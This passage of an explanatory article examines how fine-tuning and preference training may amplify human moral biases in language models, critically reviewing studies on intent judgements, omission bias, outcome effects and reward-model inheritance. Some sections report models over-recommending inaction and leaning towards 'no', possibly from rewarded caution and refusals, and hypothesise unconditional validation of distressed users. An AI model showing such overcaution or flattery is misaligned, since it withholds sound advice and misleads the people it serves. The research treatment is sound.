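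Few prompts concern anyone's conduct, so the reward model's estimate of b is uncertain. Even if the raters had no bias, an estimate from 100 relevant pairs would typically differ from zero by about 0.2. When β is 0.1, that error is enough to move a model from 50/50 to 88/12. Training therefore amplifies chance errors as well as biases. If the dataset had few such pairs, a lopsided model is weak evidence that the raters were biased. A reward model that also learns from related prompts may have a smaller error.

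Developers may also stop training early. If they stop when the log-odds have moved halfway, the model in the main example is at 88/12 instead of 98/2. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the distortion but cannot remove it, because the model is still moving towards a biased target.

Other preferences may have the opposite effect. For example, raters may also value caution about people's motives. If this gives the response that doesn't condemn an advantage of 0.5, the net difference is 0.1 in its favour, and the share of condemning responses falls from 50% to 27%. Because a low β magnifies small differences, a modest change in what raters value can reverse the outcome.

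A starting model that almost never condemns may change little. Shapira and colleagues say that confidence in the starting model effectively eliminates amplification, but that confidence has to be extreme when the penalty is weak. A 1% share of condemning responses can still rise to 36%, as the table shows, while a 0.01% share would rise only to about 0.5%.

Measurements of real models before and after fine-tuning are therefore necessary to find out how much of the predicted change occurs.

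### When only some raters are biased

A bias can affect the reward even if most raters don't share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about raters whose judgement changes under stress. If f is the share of labels that raters give in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes their chance of preferring a response, then

overall probability = normal probability + f × δ.

For example, if a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain response, the overall probability that a label favors that response rises from 50% to 53%. Its fitted reward rises by about 0.12 relative to the other response. With β = 0.1, this multiplies its odds by 3.3, so a model that was equally likely to give either response would now give this one 77% of the time. The same formula applies to a lasting habit of blame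 that only some raters have. Taking a majority vote on each pair does not remove the bias.

Raters who work together may also judge alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but an auditor who treats the 1,000 raters as independent will be far too confident in their estimate of it.

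They propose that raters under strain prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and delay advice. They predict that this preference grows as raters see more distressing material. Models that learned from such raters should show the pattern most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on factual questions. When users are in distress, these models should offer more validation relative to advice or suggestions of outside help. When a message might call for either support or a safety refusal, they should lean towards support. Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts. None of these predictions concerns blame, though unconditional validation could include agreeing with a user that someone else was at fault.

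The hypothesis that exposure changes raters' preferences is still untested, and testing it would require companies' private records or a controlled experiment. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, and much less is known about people who compare responses.

The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3 8B, saved after successive stages of training, and collect five responses to each prompt from each version. It is meant to test whether the proposed measures of comfort and validation are reliable. It cannot show that stressed raters caused a difference between the versions, partly because another model, GPT-4o, judged the newly generated preference pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a model acting as judge can pass on its own bias, which would make the bias harder to trace to the people it came from.

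## Testing models before and after fine-tuning

An auditor with access to both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model can give them the same matched pairs and compare their intent gaps. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli did this in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. In each of their 80 stories, a person knowingly causes a side effect and does not care about it. The effect is harmful in 40 and helpful in the other 40. In one harmful story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies. The model answers "Did Bill intentionally cause the death of babies?" with a number from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional).

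A language model picks each word partly at random, so its answer to the same question can vary. Raimondi and colleagues therefore collected 283 answers to every story from each version of each model. The table gives the mean ratings. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Base, harm | Base, help | Base, gap | Fine-tuned, harm | Fine-tuned, help | Fine-tuned, gap |
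|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap was larger after fine-tuning in all six models. The human gap of 3.15 is a rough benchmark, because it comes from an earlier experiment in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 stories. With so few people, chance could move it by about half a point either way. After fine-tuning, the Llama and Mistral models had about half the human gap, Gemma-2-2B about the same gap as humans, and Gemma-2-27B almost twice the human gap. Raimondi and colleagues say their results are consistent with the view that models often amplify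 human biases, but only the two larger Gemma models exceeded the human figure. The gap grew with model size among the Gemma models but not between the two Llama models.

In every model except Gemma-2-27B, fine-tuning raised the ratings for helpful side effects as well as harmful ones, which the gap alone does not show. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have smaller gaps than people because they rate helpful effects about two points higher, not because they rate harmful effects as less intentional. If a developer's rule counts only what a person was aiming at, nearly all of these ratings should be close to zero, and fine-tuning moved most of them further from zero. An auditor should therefore report both averages along with the gap.

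### Whether the base models could do the task

A base model may have a small gap because it judges harm and help alike, or because its numbers have little to do with the story, as could happen if it continues the text instead of answering the question. The base ratings all lie between 3.5 and 5.6, near the middle of the scale, where the averages would also fall if the models were guessing.

A rough calculation supports this worry. In each run, base Llama-3.1-8B rated all 40 stories once, and its average rating varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.62. If the ratings within a run were independent, its ratings of a single story had a standard deviation of about 0.62 × √40, or 3.9. Whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of only 3.2. Ratings within a run may have been somewhat correlated, which would lower the estimate of 3.9, but the ratings still seem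 to be largely noise.

Base Gemma-2-9B had a gap of 0.51, too large to be sampling noise, so its ratings already leaned in the same direction as people's. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that base models acquire a weak form of the asymmetry from human writing and that fine-tuning amplifies it. Elsewhere they describe fine-tuning as introducing the bias, and their figures fit either description.

Control questions would help decide between them. An auditor can ask, on the same scale, whether Bill knew that the gadget would kill babies, and whether a man who poisons his rival meant to hurt him. If a base model does not rate these highly, its small intent gap is uninformative. Showing the model a few worked examples about neutral events may help it use the scale. The auditor could also measure the probabilities the model assigns to "on purpose" and "by accident" as the next words of a sentence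 about Bill, which is closer to what a base model has learned to do.

Even if the base models understood the task, the comparison could show only that something in fine-tuning widened the gap. Raimondi and colleagues leave open how much instruction data and preference data each contributed. Measuring that requires fine-tuning the same base model on different data.

### Repeated samples are not separate people

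The number of answers, 283, matches the number of people in an earlier study that used the same stories. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that many answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from many independent people, but their significance tests still treat each run as a participant. Extra runs, like extra raters, provide no information about other stories.

For the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, 283 runs give the gap to within about 0.07 points. But suppose each harmful story has a helpful counterpart, and the gap varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 40 pairs, the 95% interval would then be about ±0.9 points (1.96 × 3/√40), however many runs there are. The increases after fine-tuning, which range from 1.4 to 5.7 points, would exceed that margin, but Gemma-2-9B's 0.7-point lead over people would fall within it.

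A model's repeated answers can also be far more uniform than people's. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave Knobe's chairman story to four fine-tuned models. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional every time and never called the help intentional, a gap of 100 percentage points, compared with 59 among Knobe's respondents. Llama 2 had a smaller gap than the other models.

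A model can show a gap of 100 points without having a stronger asymmetry than people, because fine-tuning may have sharpened a slight preference for one answer until the model gives it nearly every time. The chairman story is also famous, so these models had probably trained on descriptions of the experiment and its results. The models' ratings of responsibility were closer to the human ones. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave more blame for the harm than people did, but also more praise for the help.

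### Layer patching

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find where in a model the asymmetry arises and to remove it without further training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word and passes an updated list to the next layer. The last list determines the answer.

The researchers first averaged the activations for harmful stories and for helpful ones, then measured the difference between the two averages at each layer. The difference was small throughout the base models and large in the middle-to-late layers of the fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence about bias, because stories about harm and help have different meanings. A model that processes them correctly must produce different activations for them, even if it gives both the same rating for intent.

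Layer patching is a more direct test because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the answer. The researchers ran a story through the base model, copied its activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the fine-tuned model finish, repeating this for each layer. Patching the most effective layer in each model reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. They concluded that the bias is in a specific set of layers and that patching one critical layer is enough to remove it.

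The procedure does not support that conclusion. As printed, the algorithm takes the base model's activations after layer *l* and feeds them into the fine-tuned model's layer *l* + 1. Those activations depend on all the base model's layers up to *l*, so a patch at layer 15 replaces all of the first fifteen layers. A patch at the top layer would replace every layer. The gap therefore has to fall to roughly the base model's level at some point as the patch moves up, wherever the bias is. To test one layer, the researchers would have to keep the fine-tuned activations that enter it and swap only that layer's own contribution.

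The reported gaps are also the best of many attempts, because the researchers picked the layer with the smallest gap on the same 80 stories they used to report the result. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers to choose from, and its patched gap of 0.00 is even smaller than the base model's gap of 0.24. This may be luck, or the hybrid's answers may depend less on the story than either original model's do. A model that answered 5 every time would also have no gap. The paper doesn't give the ratings behind the patched gaps, so this second explanation is hard to rule out.

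Raimondi and colleagues gave the patched models four standard tests to check for damage. Their average scores were lower than those of the fine-tuned models, by 1.1 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2 for Mistral-7B and 1.5 for Gemma-2-9B. Scores changed much more than these averages on MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

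| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 45.1% | 54.1% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TruthfulQA | 45.4% | 60.2% | 55.4% |

Mistral lost almost ten points on TruthfulQA, but its average barely changed because it gained on MMLU and a third test. On MMLU, all three patched models moved at least three-quarters of the way back to the base model's score, whether that meant a loss or a gain. This suggests that patching reversed much of the fine-tuning, and that the intent gap disappeared along with other things the models had learned.

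A fairer trial would use half of the stories to choose the layer and the other half to measure the gap. It would also include stories in which someone wants to cause the harm, because a patched model that has lost only the side-effect effect should still call that harm intentional.

### Omission bias and the lean towards "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models either to advise on realistic moral dilemmas or to answer as a person would. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes their four studies. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 people from a representative US sample. Each model and person responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and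 the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

The models also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Anyone who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other, but a model may answer "no" to both.

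Asking both versions lets researchers separate a model's preference for inaction from its tendency to answer "no". Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether to leave, and 60% of the time when asked whether to stay. It then favours staying in 80% of its answers to the first question and 40% of its answers to the second. The average, 60%, estimates its preference for staying. The tendency to answer "no" moves each figure 20 points away from that average. A researcher who asked only the first question would greatly overstate the model's preference for inaction.

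The second study, with 474 new participants, used such rewordings and found both biases again, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The third found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was an exception and did not lean towards "no".

Spranca and colleagues used the cayenne pepper case to measure whether people judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful omission. Recommending inaction is slightly different. An adviser who has read only a paragraph about someone's problem may have good reason to be cautious. Matched pairs of harmful acts and omissions would test for omission bias more directly.

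In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version that Meta fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, but the base model and Centaur did not. Centaur's result shows that fine-tuning does not always produce these biases. The fine-tuning data seems to make the difference. The base model's result is harder to interpret, because a model that answers nearly at random would also seem unbiased.

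Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. This differs from copying raters' moral habits. People preferred inaction less strongly than the models did and had no comparable lean towards answering "no", so ordinary moral judgement is an unlikely source of that lean. Raters or developers who reward caution and refusals could have produced it.

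Other tests do not show a general preference for leaving things alone. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reports that those models on average preferred change to the status quo, and that another group of researchers had found the opposite.

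Obedience to rules can also look like omission bias. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 fine-tuned models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of a gang. Nineteen models usually kept to the rules, and newer models from most companies did so more firmly than older ones. Refusing to kill the leader both obeys the rule and avoids action, so a dilemma like this can't distinguish obedience from omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found that models favour inaction even when acting breaks no rule, which is better evidence of omission bias.

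The lean towards "no" depends heavily on the answer options researchers offer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models judged more negatively when they had to answer yes or no than when they used a rating scale.

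When a model favours one answer to a yes-or-no question, the cause is hard to identify, because "yes" is a particular word, usually comes before "no", and affirms whatever the question asks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these features separately in 1.35 million trials, using twenty dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a pull towards "no", the largest effect of the word alone was −0.70. Claude Sonnet 5 instead favoured the word "yes".

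Several of the newest models seemed almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, because their biases cancelled each other out. With neutral labels in place of "yes" and "no", some still leaned towards one verdict, by as much as 0.42. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently less biased. An auditor therefore has to measure the lean towards "no" in each model rather than apply a standard correction.

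### Outcome effects in older and newer models

Almeida and colleagues tested the outcome effect with a story in which someone takes a risk that ends either badly or without harm. They first asked GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 to estimate the risk. They then revealed the ending and asked for a second estimate, along with ratings of the person's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

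Among people, the largest effect of a bad outcome was a Cohen's *d* of 0.83. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects on all six ratings ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. For Gemini Pro, only the risk estimates changed, but it produced just 28 valid answers.

Cohen's *d* exaggerates the contrast between models and people because a model's repeated answers vary little, and dividing by a small standard deviation gives a large *d*. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. At the models' standard deviation, the same difference in ratings between the two endings that gave people a *d* of 0.83 would give about 1.5. The smaller standard deviation could therefore account for the smallest of the models' effects but not for the largest. An auditor who compares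 models with people should report the difference in scale points.

When Almeida and colleagues showed GPT-4 both endings together, its ratings of risk, recklessness and negligence no longer changed with the ending. It put the probability of the bad outcome at 50% for both endings in all 99 valid trials, but still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad one. People's ratings also differed less between endings when they saw both, though blame and punishment still differed more than the other ratings. For Claude 2.1, the effect of the ending on blame instead rose from 4.47 to 6.37. Showing both endings together therefore does not reliably remove the outcome effect from a model's judgements of blame.

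The researchers tested no base versions of these models, so the results do not show whether fine-tuning caused the effect. The models date from 2023, and there seems to be no published test of whether the newest models blame people more after a bad outcome.

The closest recent evidence concerns probability estimates. Jhang gave models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash short everyday situations and asked how likely a particular outcome was. Some versions left out what had happened, while others revealed it and asked the model what it would have predicted from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. Comparing these estimates shows how much knowing the outcome shifts the prediction and how much the instruction helps.

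The study mainly tested whether asking for five weighted estimates reduces such biases more than asking for one. Across hindsight and four other kinds of bias, 11 of 45 preregistered tests confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the size Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter. The open model gpt-oss-120b made larger errors when estimating the chance of an event after being told it had happened.

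None of this measures blame, but an auditor could add a question about it. Kneer and Machery traced much of people's extra blame to inflated estimates of risk. If a model's risk estimates stay the same when the prompt includes the outcome, but its blame ratings still rise, the extra blame must have another source.

### Less fault than people find

In medical cases, fine-tuned models find fault less readily than people do, the opposite of what we would expect if they copied and exaggerated people's habits of blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In its stories, two patients need the same kidney. One has no history of unhealthy habits, and the other drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly.

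On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But the models agreed much less than people did that it was the patient's own fault he did not receive the kidney. People's answers did not depend in this way on whether the question mentioned responsibility or fault.

The models also acted on their judgements differently from people. People gave the kidney to the patient without the unhealthy history 67.6% of the time. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%, and most chose at random instead. On an unfairness scale from 1 to 7, the models rated a decision based on the patient's behaviour 5.6, while people rated it 3.9. There were exceptions, such as Llama-4-Scout, which chose the patient without the unhealthy history almost every time.

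The models also gave more weight than people did to what the patient could have known, and less to the result. The models assigned much less responsibility and fault when he had no way of learning about the health risk, while people's ratings barely changed.

Hosseini and colleagues think that preference training probably encourages equal treatment but does not explain the whole pattern. They tested no base models, so how much preference training contributes remains unknown. They also included no matching stories in which healthy behaviour leads to a good result, so the models' reluctance to find fault does not rule out a negativity effect. The models might be even more reluctant to praise. Still, a model with a large intent gap may not blame people harshly, so an auditor needs separate questions to measure the two.

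### How the form of a test changes the result

Raimondi and colleagues used one prompt template throughout. This kept their models comparable, but another wording might not produce the same gaps. Experiments on other moral questions suggest that wording can matter a great deal.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a test in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Across 50,000 scenarios with the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", a small Llama 2 chatbot seemed to have clear preferences about whom to save. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed those preferences. The model now chose "(B)" in nearly all its valid answers, whatever "(B)" contained. A small model from 2023 may be unusually sensitive, but larger models also change their verdicts.

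Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited the Reddit stories and changed the instructions that came with them, then had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decide who was at fault. The verdict stayed the same across structured versions of the instructions in only 67.6% of cases, and in only 35.7% when a version with no instructions was included. Repeating the same question changed the verdict 4–13% of the time, so most of this instability came from the instructions.

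Single sentences in the story also changed verdicts. Models blamed the narrator more if she added that most people she had talked to thought she had overreacted, so both versions of a matched pair should contain the same hints about what other people think. Verdicts changed most easily in stories where a model had found nobody at fault.

Matched pairs protect the intent gap from some of these problems, because both versions can use the same question, labels and instructions, but the protection is incomplete if the auditor measures the gap in percentage points. Suppose that a base model answers "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether the harm was intentional, and 10% of the time when asked about the help. Fine-tuning then makes it more likely to answer "no" whichever story it reads, lowering the log-odds of "yes" by 2 in both. The rates fall to 17% and 1.5%, and the gap shrinks from 50 points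 to about 15. The difference in log-odds is 2.6 before and after, so comparing log-odds would show that the asymmetry had not changed.

Ratings near the end of a scale can also hide a change in bias. The fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B gave harmful effects an average of 9.92 out of 10, which leaves almost no room for a higher rating if the asymmetry gets stronger. Huang found that yes–no biases almost vanished on dilemmas where a model strongly favoured one answer, and were largest where it was nearly undecided. A test that uses only extreme stories, such as the one about the gadget that kills babies, could miss a bias that appears when the model judges a rude joke. The stories should therefore include mild harms as well as grave ones.

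One remedy is to average over several forms of the question. Sauter and Schirmer used three wordings, put the options in both orders and repeated each combination ten times, for 60 answers per story. An auditor can do the same with the base and fine-tuned models and report how much the intent gap varies between wordings. If the gap varies more between wordings than between the two models, the test has not shown that fine-tuning made a difference.

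Another remedy is to let the model answer in its own words. Huang had models describe in free text what they would do, then had two other models, from different companies, classify each answer. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The results also closely matched ratings on a scale, with a median correlation of 0.87.

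Judgements of intent may be harder to classify than decisions about what to do. If a model writes that the chairman "knew he would harm the environment and went ahead", a classifier that shows the side-effect effect itself may label the harm intentional, but not label the help intentional when "help" replaces "harm" in the same sentence. The auditor can reduce this risk by giving the classifier separate categories for "intentional" and "knowing but not intentional", and asking people to check a sample with the words "harm" and "help" blanked out.

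## Separating the effect of the data from the effect of pretraining

The intent gap widened after fine-tuning in all six models that Raimondi and colleagues compared. Biased raters could have caused this, but there are at least five other possible causes.

The base model may have learned the tendency from human writing, and fine-tuning may only have made it more apparent. Fine-tuning may also have made the model better at interpreting the question, revealing a bias that near-random answers had hidden. The company may have trained the model to avoid and condemn harm, which could make it more likely to call harm intentional, regardless of what its raters think. Another model may have written the example answers and passed on its own tendencies. The result could also be due to chance, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and two runs on the same data can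 produce different models.

Research on biases unrelated to blame offers some evidence on the second cause, a better grasp of the question. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for the certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure prize to a risky one that is worth more on average. In one version of a question, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, both chances are four times as high, which makes the $3,000 certain. The bias score is the increase in the share of answers that choose the $3,000 from the first version to the second. It was 0.00 for the base model GPT-3 and 0.24 and 0.67 for two fine-tuned successors. For Mistral, it was 0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.29 after.

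The base Mistral model's score rose to 0.31 when the researchers showed it a few unrelated choices beforehand, such as one between a white and a black shirt. The model seems to have already had the bias and needed only examples of the format. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so familiarity with the format cannot explain every increase. Itzhak and colleagues left open whether the biases came from pretraining or from the fine-tuning data.

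### Swapping the instruction data

To separate the effect of the instruction data from that of pretraining, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan contains examples of more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers trained each pairing three times, with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) each time, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 cognitive biases. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to one containing something meant to trigger the bias, and gives a score from −1 to 1.

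Each model therefore has a list of 32 scores, and the researchers could measure how far apart two lists are. If the instruction data shape the biases, models trained on Flan should have similar lists whichever base model they started from. If pretraining shapes them, models with the same base should have similar lists whichever dataset they trained on.

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group, and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Its score is

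(b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

A score near 1 means that a model is much closer to its own group than to the other, and 0 means that it is equally far from both. The average score was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by base model and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. Random groups scored 0.014. An algorithm given no information about the models' training searched for the two most natural groups, and its groups also scored 0.104.

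The base model clearly mattered more than the dataset, but both effects were small. Models with the same base were on average about 11% closer in their biases than models with different bases, and models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer than models with different data. Two models with the same base could still have quite different biases.

One result helps explain how fine-tuning can be necessary for a bias to show even if the choice of dataset matters little. The researchers measured how much more readily a model accepts a valid argument when its conclusion is believable than when the argument is about invented things. The two base models had almost the same score, 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After training on Flan, OLMo averaged −0.23 and T5 0.10; after training on Tulu-2, they averaged −0.20 and 0.08. Fine-tuning moved the two models in opposite directions, and the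 choice of dataset made little difference.

The intent gap could work the same way. A base model might have almost no gap and still be disposed to develop a large one after any ordinary fine-tuning. Raimondi and colleagues could not test this, because each company had fine-tuned its own base model on its own data.

### What the swap leaves open

Four of the 32 biases come fairly close to the subject, though none is the side-effect effect, omission bias or the effect of outcomes on blame. The fundamental attribution error is explaining other people's actions by their character instead of their circumstances. Self-serving bias is taking credit for successes and blaming failures on something else. Hindsight bias is seeing past events as more predictable than they were. Kneer and Machery found that it accounts for much of the extra blame people assign after bad outcomes. Negativity bias is giving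 more weight to negative information, though the test doesn't compare blame with praise. The table shows the average scores over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Self-serving bias | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

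Only hindsight bias follows the overall pattern, with T5 scoring higher than OLMo on both datasets. The models showed almost no fundamental attribution error, and their self-serving bias was similar throughout. Negativity bias seems to depend on the instruction data, since both base models scored below zero after training on Tulu-2 and above zero after Flan, but this may be chance. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.68, −0.03 and 0.10, although they did equally well on a general knowledge test. The average difference between the datasets is only about twice its standard error, and among 32 biases, one or two differences of that size would be likely by chance.

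The training method may have increased the base model's influence on the results. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The average scores of their models correlated only moderately with those of the fully fine-tuned originals (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

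A replication partly addresses this objection. It used six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. For scores on individual scenarios, grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.014, compared with 0.066 and 0.034 in the main experiment.

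Both experiments compared only two base models, which can differ in design and size as well as in pretraining data. The instruction datasets may also have been too alike, since Tulu-2 includes samples from both Flan and ShareGPT. Neither experiment varied the preference data, through which raters' biases are most likely to enter.

Swapping datasets can reveal only the effect of differences between them. Most people show the side-effect effect, so two ordinary datasets may reflect it to about the same degree. Replacing one with the other would then leave the model's intent gap unchanged, even if the labels had caused the entire gap.

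### Where the data made a difference

Instruction data can have a large effect when two datasets consistently treat a topic differently. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two instruction datasets, WildChat or Alpaca, then asked them 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and about 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca contains machine-written examples, and 67% of its relevant answers support the position they discuss. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, while training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and made supportive answers more common.

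Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the new models learned this tendency from an older model, and an intent gap could spread the same way.

Further training on two common preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, changed the models' stances very little. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. The researchers therefore had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the data always marked the supportive answer as preferred, and the other reversed the labels.

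The effect of these labels depended on the training method. Direct Preference Optimization raised the small Llama model's average probability of supporting immigration by 0.53 when the labels favoured support. When the labels favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards opposing it. Training with PPO, which used a separate reward model, hardly changed the probability of support in either case (0.00 and −0.02). Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. A model can therefore fail to show a bias that is present in its preference data.

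Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model from successive stages of training, and these give further evidence that the content of preference data matters. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Base models mostly treated the coin as fair. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct also did so until its preference training, when it began to favour the result that led to the harmless task.

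OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same sequence of stages without developing this preference. Its preference data compared stronger with weaker reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's data compared chat responses. This suggests that the kind of comparison matters more than preference training itself, though the two models' training also differed in other ways. The company's safety rules are therefore also a plausible cause of an intent gap. If training for harmlessness is responsible, the gap should be larger for dangerous side effects than for harmless but unwelcome ones, such as ugly street furniture.

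The Llama comparison by Cheung and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning also matters for moral judgement. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, not pretraining, introduces bias about whose military action was justified.

### Where the base model's influence lasted

Reward models also start out as language models, so some of their biases may come from pretraining rather than from the raters' labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". The researchers found a similar difference between the pretrained versions of Gemma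 and Llama.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on different base models, using identical data and settings. The difference between the reward models narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 preference pairs. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then, reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the others. Ordinary preference data contains far fewer pairs in which the choice depends on someone's intentions, so a reward model's judgements of intent may come more from its base model than from its raters.

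In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of the starting model and the preference data by testing every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training algorithms. They measured how the models balanced honesty against kindness, for example when giving a friend an opinion of her cake. The starting model seemed to matter more than either the dataset or the algorithm, but both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

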